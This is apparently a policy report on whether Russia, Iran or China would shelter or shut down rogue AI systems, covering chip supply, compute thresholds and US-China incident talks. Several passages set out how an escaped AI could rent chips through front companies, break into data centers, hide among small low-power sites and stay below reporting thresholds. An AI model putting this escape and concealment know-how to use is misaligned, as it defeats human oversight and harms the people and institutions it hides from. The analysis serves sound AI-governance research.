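Gref probably meant the Ascend 950, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. If so, Sberbank would be in line behind China's largest internet companies. ByteDance alone has ordered $5.6 billion worth of the 950PR. The whole Russian market for AI accelerators came to 62.7 billion rubles (about $800 million) in 2025, according to an estimate by the Russian analysts TAdviser that Tom's Hardware cites, so Huawei wouldn't put Sberbank first for the money.

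Beijing could move Sberbank up the queue for chips for political reasons. Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options* cites a Wall Street Journal report that chips were so scarce that Chinese officials were supervising who got them. On the day Gref spoke, Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration calling for closer cooperation on AI. The declaration isn't known to have included any chips, and Gref still said only that he hoped to get some.

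Chinese chip factories have been cautious about Russian customers. TSMC stopped making the Russian-designed Baikal and Elbrus processors after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the Russian government then looked into moving production to the Chinese companies SMIC and Hua Hong. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* says that Chinese manufacturers are unwilling because they fear American secondary sanctions. This is some of the best evidence that sanctions deter SMIC. But if Huawei sold Ascend chips to Sberbank, SMIC's customer would still be Huawei, and SMIC wouldn't have to deal with Russia.

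Sberbank has kept building AI models in the meantime. On November 26 it released GigaChat 4, an open-weight model with 708 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token (Faisal, 2026, *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*). At one byte per parameter, the model would fit on eight 950PRs, so even a small delivery would be useful to the bank. Sberbank may already own some Chinese accelerators, from Huawei or a competitor. Tom's Hardware describes its existing hardware as a mixture of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and Russian products, but doesn't name the Chinese ones.

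Russian chips won't replace imports soon. In January, Sberbank bought 41.9 percent of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer. In September, CNews' *В октябре Сбербанк выкупит зеленоградского производителя чипов «НМ-Тех»* (2026) reported that the bank would also buy the chipmaker NM-Tech for up to 19 billion rubles. NM-Tech is part of a project to make 28-nanometer chips, according to iXBT's *Сбер превращается в крупного производителя чипов* (2026). TSMC was already mass-producing such chips in 2011.

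Sberbank also has its own prototype processor, which does a little over a trillion operations a second, Kommersant's *«Сбер» разработал собственный чип для ИИ-вычислений* (2026) reported on November 30. An Ascend 910C does about 1,500 times as many, though the two figures may not measure the same kind of operation. Baikal Electronics plans more powerful AI chips, but they probably won't arrive until 2029 or 2030, according to www1.ru's *Russian Answer to Nvidia* (2026), and the company would still have to find a factory to make them.

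### How much computing power Russia has

Russian data centers had about 10,000 GPUs in March 2025, according to www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025). Executives at the telecom company Rostelecom and the cloud company MTS Web Services thought the country would need 70,000 by 2030. The most popular models were Nvidia's H100 and the older A100. If all 10,000 had been H100s, Russia would have just reached METR's threshold for a large rogue population. If all had been A100s, they would have been equivalent to at most about 3,300 H100s, since Nvidia rates the H100 as three to six times as powerful.

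This is a rough industry estimate, and it may leave out military and other secret systems. By that estimate, a shipment of 17,000 average Ascend chips, enough to reach METR's threshold, would have at least doubled the computing power in Russia's data centers. At Huawei's September price, it would also have cost about as much as Russian buyers spent on all AI accelerators in 2025. The Russian government would notice a purchase that large, and many people would already have plans for the chips before they arrived.

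Russia has probably added a lot of hardware since then. GPU use in Russian clouds was about six times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to a study by the cloud provider Reg.Oblako (summarized in ServerNews, *Спрос на GPU-инфраструктуру в России за год взлетел в шесть раз*, 2026). Customers may be using existing chips more heavily or moving work to the cloud from their own machines, so the increase doesn't mean that Russia has six times as many chips.

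Many of the GPUs in Russia are also poorly suited to large models. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) reports that the card Russian companies used most was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card with 16 gigabytes of memory. It would take about 100 of them to hold Kimi K3. The accelerator that sold the most units in 2025 was the RTX 4060, which is made for video games.

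Russia's official ambitions were once much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes a plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. Any one would have had at least as many GPUs as all of Russia's data centers combined had in 2025.

By June 2026, Russia had suspended 38 data center projects over three years because of energy shortages and high financing costs, according to TechCentral.ie's *Russia shuts down 38 data centres due to energy crisis* (2026). Banks complained in 2024 that finding land for a 60-megawatt site in Moscow or St. Petersburg could take up to three years. These problems matter less for a rogue AI than for Sberbank. Russia's data centers had about 2.6 gigawatts of grid capacity in April 2024, by The Russia Program's figures, and a cluster at METR's threshold would need about 1 percent of that.

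### Nvidia servers for sale on Telegram

Chinese companies are already offering Russia AI chips, but the chips are American. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, a November 2026 investigation, identified several Chinese firms advertising restricted Nvidia hardware to Russian buyers on public Telegram channels. One of them, Foshan Runli Technology (Runli Tech), has had a Russian-language channel since July 2023 and has posted dozens of these advertisements since November 2025.

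On October 12, Runli Tech said it was selling 80 servers with B300s, which are among Nvidia's most advanced chips. The servers were in Malaysia, and the company planned to ship them to Hong Kong and then to Russia or elsewhere. Another post the same day advertised two servers with eight H200s each and official import into Russia, including customs clearance and all the documents.

The larger offer, 80 servers with eight chips each, comes to 640 B300s. A B300 can do about 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations per second as an Ascend 950, so on paper the servers would match about 4,300 Ascend 950s. At 8 bits, the precision used for H100-equivalents, the ratio is about 4.5, and the servers would match about 2,900 Ascend 950s, or 14 percent of METR's threshold. By either measure, this little-known trader's advertisement offered more computing power than Huawei's bid to the Egyptian government.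 Each server would also have enough memory to hold a full copy of Kimi K3.

Runli Tech's advertisement doesn't prove that it delivered any servers. The company may never have had them, or may have been looking for a buyer before paying for them, and several traders could be advertising the same stock. Runli Tech declined to comment. Trade data show that it has shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years, but WireScreen doesn't report that the advertised servers reached Russia.

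American rules seem to worry Runli Tech. On November 19, the day the new US license requirements took effect, it warned customers that having GPUs in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed that it could legally re-export them. The warning could mean the rules are working, or it could be a way to prepare buyers for higher prices.

### Whether Ascends would add much

Even if Huawei never sells a chip to Russia, Chinese traders could supply a haven with Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (median estimate; range 290,000 to 1.6 million). If traders sent 1.5 percent of the median on to one other country, that country would reach METR's threshold. Most of those chips are presumably in use in Chinese data centers, but the smuggling network of traders, warehouses and shipping routes exists.

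Resold Nvidia chips would also suit a rogue AI better than Ascends, because an escaped American model probably runs on Nvidia hardware already and would not need to be ported. Ascends are less of an obstacle for Russian models, because many of them are built on Chinese ones. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its language models on Alibaba's Qwen, and The Russia Program says that Yandex and Sberbank have reportedly built on Chinese models too.

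Ascend exports would probably add little to what Russia can already get if it wants a few hundred or a few thousand chips, but they would matter more to a government that wanted tens of thousands. Smuggled hardware arrives in batches, at a premium and without reliable support. The Russia Program describes the resulting data centers as more expensive and less reliable than those in countries not under sanctions. Allen Maggard of C4ADS told Tom's Hardware that the Russian defense industry can afford Western chips for individual weapons, at least for now, but the civilian technology sector can't. Huawei could offer that sector a steady supply of chips, spare parts and engineers.

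Ascends would also matter more if Washington managed to close the route through Malaysia, because the better export controls on American chips work, the more a haven would need Huawei's. Those controls therefore can't be assessed separately from whether China would sell Ascends.

### Who would get the chips in Russia

A rogue AI would face a lot of competition for any chips that reached Russia. WireScreen says Russia uses advanced chips mainly for its defense industry. Miller's *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent* reports that Russia has smuggled in thousands of chips, including high-end GPUs, for AI-enabled drones. A rogue AI couldn't use chips inside drones or in closed military networks that it can't reach.

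Sberbank would have a strong claim on the rest. It wants to become the leading supplier of AI services to its customers, and in November Gref said he was open to buying data centers, according to rb.ru's *«Хотим стать компанией номер один»* (2026). Kiselev's *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) describes Sberbank's GigaChat as a niche product mainly for the Russian state sector, so much of what Sberbank runs is work the government wants done. Private companies need chips as well. CNews' *В России зафиксирован почти трехкратный рост стоимости внедрения ИИ* (2026) cites MWS Cloud figures showing that the average cost of deploying a leading language model in Russia rose from 13.7 million rubles in 2025 to 38.8 million, or about $500,000, in the summer of 2026.

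But a rogue AI could rent chips through a front company, without the government setting any aside for it, if it earned enough to pay Russian prices. If Russia's 10,000 GPUs were H100s, one percent of them would be enough to run about four copies of Kimi K3. The AI could also break into a data center and use the chips without paying. This is harder when chips are scarce, because owners keep them busy and are more likely to notice when their own work slows down.

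A population of rogue AIs at METR's threshold is much less plausible unless the government wants it there, because the banks and the army would want those chips back.

### Whether Moscow would shelter a rogue AI

Russia has some reason to protect a rogue AI that mostly hurts Russia's adversaries. The nearest precedent may be ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. Western governments have long accused Moscow of leaving ransomware gangs alone as long as they attack foreigners. If Russian authorities treated a rogue AI the same way and ignored foreign requests to shut it down, Russia would be a negligent haven.

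An important weakness in the analogy is that the police can't arrest an AI. Ransomware gangs have members who live in Russia, and they avoid Russian victims for fear of arrest, but a rogue AI might have no reason to leave Sberbank alone. Moscow might tolerate a rogue AI until its first large theft from a Russian bank, and then try to shut it down or take control of it.

The Russian government would have good access to the machines if it decided to look for a rogue AI. Kiselev writes that no global corporation would want to give Russian state agencies access to its clients' data, so a Russia-based company couldn't have won the large contract that Nebius, a Dutch company with Russian roots, signed in 2025 to supply Microsoft with computing power. The same access would help the authorities search a cloud company's servers. If state-controlled Sberbank buys more data centers, officials will be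 able to get access to more of Russia's chips by asking the bank.

Illegal cryptocurrency mining in Russia suggests that the government can overlook a lot of computers. Before it cracked down, illegal miners were using 2.5 to 3 gigawatts of electricity, mostly in Siberia and the Far East (Aris 2026, *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub*). That is at least 100 times what a cluster at METR's threshold would need. Mining equipment and AI chips look similar from the outside, since both draw steady power and produce heat.

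The crackdown freed an estimated 1.5 to 2 gigawatts, so the government was able to find and stop most of the miners once it tried. It might act sooner against a rogue AI, which is more dangerous. But it would be looking for something much smaller, since 16 chips in a rented room use about as much power as a few large electric ovens.

Chinese companies may run some of the machines in Russia. Aris reports that Alibaba and Tencent are exploring Russian cloud infrastructure, partly because Siberian electricity is cheap. If either installed Ascend chips there for its own customers, the chips would enter Russia without a sale to a Russian buyer. Beijing could then press the operator to remove a rogue AI, though Russian authorities would still control the site.

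### Iran

Iran is harder to assess. It is unclear how many accelerators it has or whether it has bought any from China, and nobody has confirmed an Ascend delivery there either. Most of what can be said about Iran as a host concerns the conditions a rogue AI would face.

Electricity is the most obvious problem. Iran has had severe shortages in recent years, and the government has repeatedly closed offices and schools to save energy. The government could still reserve enough power for a few thousand Ascend chips, but a rogue AI hiding from the government would be subject to the same blackouts as other users.

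Iran is also a dangerous place for a large data center. On March 1, 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data center in the UAE. Iran's enemies could attack a data center in Iran too, and they would have a strong reason to if it hosted a rogue AI that was attacking them.

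A single large data center in Iran would be a target, which takes away much of the advantage of a haven. A rogue AI there would be safer spread over small sites, as it would have to be in a country that was trying to shut it down. Attacking a data center in Russia would be far riskier because Russia has nuclear weapons, so Russian protection would be worth more.

Internet shutdowns would be another difficulty. During the June 2025 war with Israel, the Iranian government cut the country off from most of the global internet for several days. A rogue AI in Iran that sold services abroad, or stole from foreigners, would lose its income during such a shutdown unless the government exempted it. Copies in other countries could keep running but would lose contact with those in Iran.

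If Chinese accelerators reached Iran, the security services would probably want them first, because the chips would strengthen the kind of internet monitoring that prosecutors described in the Huawei trial. The armed forces would want them too. Since Iran probably has fewer chips to share than Russia, even a small population of rogue AIs could take computing power that a powerful agency was counting on.

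Iranian leaders would have little reason to trust a rogue AI. If it came from an American company, they might well suspect it was an American or Israeli operation, especially if it had hacking abilities and was already inside Iranian networks. They might also distrust an American warning about it. An American request to shut down a data center could look like an attempt to get Iran to disable its own computers, and the government might do nothing while it tried to work out what was true.

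Corruption could also create a haven that the government as a whole never chose. Kiselev describes how sanctions helped Iranian technology companies grow in the 2010s, until members of the elite expropriated the successful ones. A rogue AI that made money in Iran would also be attractive to seize, and it would have no owner to object. An official or commander who took a share of its income in return for electricity and protection would have a reason to hide it from the rest of the government. Something similar could happen in Russia, where Kiselev also sees weak property rights and power held by a small circle.

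If the Iranian government wanted to stop a rogue AI, it could help contain it by cutting off the country's internet. A shutdown would keep the AI from reaching foreign victims or sending out more copies, though it would also seriously harm everyone else in the country. Copies already running in Iran would keep running until someone found the machines.

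## The view that China would shut down rogue AI and work with others

Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, that their countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). If Beijing acts on those words, China would be a bad place for a rogue AI to hide.

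People who expect Beijing to act have better reasons than Xi's word. They think the Communist Party would see an uncontrolled AI in China's networks as a threat to its power, no matter whom the AI was harming. They also point out that Chinese policy documents have described the danger since 2024. Because a rogue AI could threaten any government, they expect China to help other countries, including the United States, stop one.

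### Why the Party would want it gone

The Party tries to supervise every large organization in China. Companies, charities, churches and news outlets all need official permission to operate. A population of rogue AIs would amount to an unsupervised organization. The AIs could earn money, hire people, publish, and exchange messages that no official could read. Even if they never criticized the government, they would have no leader whom the Party could summon, promote or arrest.

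On this view, Beijing would be less willing than Moscow to tolerate an AI that harmed only foreigners. The AI could start harming Chinese people at any time, and the Party wouldn't want to depend on its restraint.

China's existing AI rules are consistent with this view. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to remove illegal content, correct the model that produced it and report the matter to the authorities. The government wants a company to be responsible for every public AI service, and a rogue AI has no company behind it. But these rules are mainly about what AI tells the public, and they exempt systems that the public can't use, so they wouldn't cover an AI that quietly committed fraud from a rented server.

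The Party's desire for control gives officials a strong reason to act once they know about a rogue AI, but not necessarily to delete it. They might prefer to capture an AI with valuable hacking skills, and other governments would probably not regard that as a shutdown.

### What Chinese policy says about losing control

China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. A national standards committee published the first version in September 2024, two months before METR described much the same danger in its analysis of rogue replication. Version 2.0, from September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. It recommends that people keep the final say over important decisions and be able to halt a system in an emergency.

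In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, wrote a more technical document for developers, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It treats loss of control as a separate risk category and sorts models into three zones. Developers can deploy green models with routine monitoring, but they should restrict yellow models and suspend work on red ones or withdraw them. In the laboratory's first self-replication tests, most models were green and a few reasoning models were yellow. The tests covered models from mid-2025, and agents have become much more capable since.

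Chinese scientists have also signed statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior researchers from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Six months later in Venice, they called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies together and to report incidents to one another.

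Two other measures have legal force. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 added a general provision on AI. Separate rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025.

| Text | Whom it binds | What it asks for when control is lost |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Nobody | A way for people to halt the system |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, unless a developer adopts it | Suspending a model that crosses a red line |
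| International Dialogues statements | Nobody | Emergency plans and incident reports between governments |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Chinese authorities and network operators | Nothing specific; it calls for monitoring AI risks |
| Incident reporting rules | Network operators in China | Reports of serious incidents to Chinese authorities, often within hours |

The clearest descriptions of rogue AI are in non-binding texts, so a data center that found one would be subject to rules that weren't written with rogue AI in mind. The data center would probably have to report the AI only if it had caused enough damage to count as a serious cybersecurity incident. The report would go to Chinese officials, and the rules don't require them to share it with other countries.

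This may not matter much for a shutdown inside China, because Chinese police don't need a special law on rogue AI to disconnect a server that someone is using for fraud or hacking. The frameworks are more useful as evidence that Chinese officials would recognize a rogue AI. An official who had read either version of the governance framework would at least know that the government had warned about the danger of an AI copying itself between data centers.

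Xi's statements are harder to interpret. His demand in Shenzhen that AI remain under human control repeats a phrase from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that China needed systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. His position has been consistent for years, but the phrase about human control wasn't written in response to the incidents of 2026, and it covers everything from chatbots to nuclear weapons.

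### Why rivals might help each other

Shortly before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, three American policy specialists traveled to China to argue that losing control of AI threatens both countries. They included Steven Kelly, who once worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council, and Mark Beall, who directed AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI center. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write that neither country can manage the risk alone and that working together on it "is not a concession". They met researchers, officials and people from industry, and concluded that there was a basis for structured talks. They don't report what the Chinese officials told them, so their account is evidence that they had a friendly reception but doesn't show that China made a commitment.

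Some Chinese experts make a similar case. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter aisafetychina, summarizes an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to China's Ministry of State Security. CICIR warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world toward effective rules. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University listed loss of control over AI agents among the cross-border risks the two countries should assess together. These writers don't speak for the government, and Concordia AI promotes international cooperation on AI safety, so its newsletter may favor hopeful views.

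Part of the argument for cooperation is that rogue AI can spread between countries. Suppose 500 copies of a rogue AI are running in China and 500 in the United States. If the Chinese authorities delete theirs and the Americans don't, the surviving copies can rent or break into Chinese machines and start again. Each country therefore benefits when the other succeeds, and either could speed up the other's search by explaining how it found its own copies.

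China would have another reason to speak up if the AI was attacking Americans from Chinese servers. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warns that a country could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. In RAND's exercises, the former and current US officials regarded a cyberattack by China as an act of war. Beijing would want to persuade people like them that it hadn't ordered the attack, and a denial wouldn't be enough, because China would also deny an attack it had ordered. It might have to show American investigators server logs or a sample of the AI's code. Keeping quiet could be more dangerous than sharing this evidence, which is probably the best reason to expect cooperation from a government that doesn't trust Washington.

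A near miss in 2026 shows how such a mistake could happen. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), which retells a CNN report, an American military analyst used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Evidence forged on purpose by a rogue AI might be harder to catch than an ordinary chatbot's fabrication.

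China and the United States share an interest in stopping rogue AI, but not always to the same degree. If a rogue AI mostly harmed American companies, Beijing would still have reasons to stop it, but less urgent ones than Washington's. The two countries' interests overlap most for an AI that spreads quickly and attacks everyone, and much less for one that runs quietly on a few dozen chips and steals from foreigners.

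### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers each military's own systems and does not commit either country to act against an AI that has escaped.

The governments didn't formally discuss AI risks again until 2026, according to aisafetychina. At the May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. China's foreign ministry gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", which usually means terrorists and criminals. A rogue AI is also a non-state actor, though Bessent may not have been thinking of one.

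Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They began after 18 weeks, on September 20, when he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Trade officials therefore led the talks, which also covered tariffs.

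The next day Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the two sides to agree on the main AI risks, including runaway agents, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. This is the clearest sign that Washington wanted to discuss rogue AI with China. But Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face intrusion and said that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. He seems to hold companies at least partly responsible for runaway agents, an approach that doesn't help with an AI whose owner is unknown.

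### The September agreement

Less than a week later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Each published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they differ in a few words:

- The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text calls it AI.
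- The White House says the countries "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese text says they agreed on establishing it.
- The White House promises the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text promises it "in November 2026".

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese text doesn't mention this. These differences matter less than what the texts have in common, because none of them would change what happens in a crisis. Both describe the channel as agreed but not yet established. Neither defines an incident, and the passages on AI don't mention loss of control or require either government to report anything.

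A threshold for reports would be hard to set. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. Huxiu says the two sides disagreed about who would decide which incidents qualify, and that China objected to one side deciding alone. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had made the same point in May, writing that China would exchange incident reports but wouldn't be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined.

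If the threshold for warnings is too low, most warnings sent through the channel will be about minor incidents. Huxiu reports that CLTR, a British organization, counted 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If the threshold is too high, the governments won't warn each other until a rogue AI has become a national security threat, and by then it may have thousands of copies. A rogue AI with 16 chips and a small income from fraud would be far easier to stop, but it would probably fall below any threshold that military and trade officials chose.

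The most detailed Chinese proposal comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* argues that when a model gets out of control or escapes, China and the US both need to find out immediately and judge how dangerous it is. It proposes rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a government that fails to report. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been short in September and that they would take up specific problems in November. The account isn't an official source, but it is unlikely to have published a proposal that Beijing strongly opposed.

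### What happened in Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and repeated that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

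Trump and Xi then met for about an hour, and their governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed on AI. Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention military AI, but it says Xi called for coordination on safety risks, which Bessent's reported remarks leave out. Neither account mentions the dialogue or the incident channel.

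There is no public confirmation that the November dialogue took place or that the channel works. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, appeared on November 24, five days after the leaders met, with a caption that still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. Officials may have held it privately in Shenzhen, the two governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised, or they may have missed the date. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

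Washington has also limited the scope of the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Cooperation against rogue AI could therefore fail even if China is willing.

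### From concern to action

China's stated concern about rogue AI would probably lead it to shut down a rogue system inside its borders. The Party wants control, the authorities have broad powers over anyone who runs a data center, and the policy documents show that at least some officials understand the danger. This is a prediction from incentives, but they all favor a shutdown once the authorities know about the system. The authorities might not be able to find it, however, and local officials might not want to report it.

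It is a longer step from acting at home to helping abroad, because "cooperation" covers requests that would cost Beijing very different amounts:

- **Sending a warning.** China tells other governments that a rogue AI is loose. This costs little if the AI came from abroad, but more if it came from a Chinese laboratory, which would be embarrassed.
- **Sharing evidence.** China explains how it found the copies and hands over samples. This would help other countries' searches but could expose how China monitors its networks.
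- **Acting on a foreign request.** China shuts down machines because Washington says a rogue AI is running on them. Beijing would have to trust American intelligence or let Americans help check it.
- **Pressing a haven.** China threatens to withhold chips or spare parts from a partner such as Russia. This could damage a relationship that Beijing values for other reasons.

The shared-interest argument is a good reason to expect warnings, at least about an AI that is spreading quickly, but a weaker reason to expect China to act on American requests, because the US government also accuses Chinese AI companies of wrongdoing. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. If US officials later reported that a rogue AI built on a Chinese open-weight model was running in a Chinese data center, Chinese officials might suspect another attempt to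 discredit their industry.

It may also be unclear who should send the warning. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants each side to alert the other to incidents involving "its models". If an American model escaped to servers in China, its developer would know the model, but only the servers' Chinese operator could monitor them. If someone in a third country released an agent built on Kimi K3, perhaps neither government would consider the agent its own.

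So far the two governments have kept the AI talks separate from their other disputes. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training models on the output of American ones. Huxiu notes that China responded and then still took part in the talks. The US kept chip export controls off the agenda, so the two sides didn't have to settle their biggest disagreement about AI before discussing incidents.

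Cooperation against crime is probably the closest precedent for joint action. In Shenzhen, Xi said work with the United States on drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud had produced good results and could go further. China has also acted against criminals abroad when they harmed its citizens. In 2023 it pressed authorities and armed groups in northern Myanmar to hand over tens of thousands of people suspected of running online scams, many of which had targeted Chinese victims. If a rogue AI in a weak neighboring state were stealing from Chinese citizens, Beijing might well insist that the neighbor shut it down.

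But in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended cooperation with the United States on drugs, cross-border crime and the return of illegal immigrants. Cooperation on drugs didn't resume until Biden and Xi met in November 2023, about 15 months later. In that time, a rogue AI that started with 1,000 copies and added 50 a week would grow to more than 4,000 copies if nobody stopped it.

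## The view that China would act late, alone or in secret

China suspended cooperation with the United States on drugs in 2022, but its police went on arresting drug dealers at home. Skeptics expect Beijing to handle a rogue AI in much the same way, dealing with the machines in China on its own schedule and telling other governments as little as it can.

"Acting" against a rogue AI could mean any of four things:

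| Step | What Chinese authorities would do | What they would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Search the suspected machines and question the operator | Very little |
| Shut down | Disconnect the machines and look for other copies | Losing a chance to study the AI |
| Tell other states | Report what they found and where the AI came from | Embarrassment, and clues to how China monitors its networks |
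| Let them verify | Give foreign experts logs, samples or access to the site | Foreign eyes on Chinese systems |

Even a skeptic can expect the first two steps eventually, because they happen inside China and serve the Party's interest in control, but the last two mostly benefit foreigners.

Even if Beijing cooperated fully, inspectors could confirm that a data center had stopped running an AI but not that nobody had kept a copy, because the weights might fit on a single disk.

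### What American negotiators heard

The most direct evidence for the skeptical view comes from Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser. In May 2026 he told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials had regarded American concerns about misalignment and loss of control as "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to the way AI was spreading in China. Four people who attended the 2024 talks in Geneva gave a similar account in the newspaper's article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. They said the Chinese delegation had dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls.

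McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks and China sent diplomats. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames this mismatch for the talks' drift into politics and trade. The Chinese delegation may have said little about rogue AI partly because few of its members knew much about it.

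All these accounts come from Americans and describe Beijing's attitude in 2024. Sullivan added that China's sense of urgency has since increased. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the talks, doubts that China was as ignorant of the risks as it claimed. If Remler is right, China's lack of interest was partly a bargaining position, and China might bargain over safety in an emergency too.

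McGuire thinks Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get American technology. He expects China to reject any agreement that would seriously limit its AI development, and he thinks nobody could verify such an agreement. He points to China's long refusal of substantive arms control with the United States. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages.

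But McGuire is writing about limits on China's own AI. China would give up much less by shutting down an escaped American model, though it would still distrust inspections. Beijing also agreed to the September incident channel without getting what McGuire says it wants. Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026), in *CEIAS Considers*, note that the summit produced no easing of export controls.

Other analysts doubted that the summit had achieved much. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". According to Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026), the channel seems to be little more than an open line between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng,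 with no standing group of technical experts.

An open line also helps only if the other side answers. Thorbecke (2026) recalls in a Bloomberg column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis. Beijing would have had to explain its own balloon on that call, so it might answer more quickly if the call were about someone else's AI.

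### Motives for delay and concealment

Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They could easily see a warning about a data center the same way. To check it, Chinese investigators would have to open machines that might hold other customers' data, while American agencies watched how fast they reacted and what they did. A false warning could also trick China into switching off chips it badly needs.

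The warning could also be an honest mistake, like the chatbot's false report about the Chinese cargo ship. CNN's sources said that error "almost started a war", according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

Chinese companies have their own reasons to keep quiet. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a program that runs on a vast number of servers, and reported it to the American nonprofit that maintains the software, as security researchers normally do. A month later, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry. A cloud company that found a rogue AI on its servers would have good reason to tell Beijing first and foreigners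 later, if at all.

Local officials may not want to tell even Beijing. If a rogue AI had run for months in a data center that a provincial government had promoted, the province's officials could expect awkward questions about who had approved the customer. They might quietly disconnect the machines and report nothing. This would remove the copies in that building, but nobody would warn other provinces to look for more.

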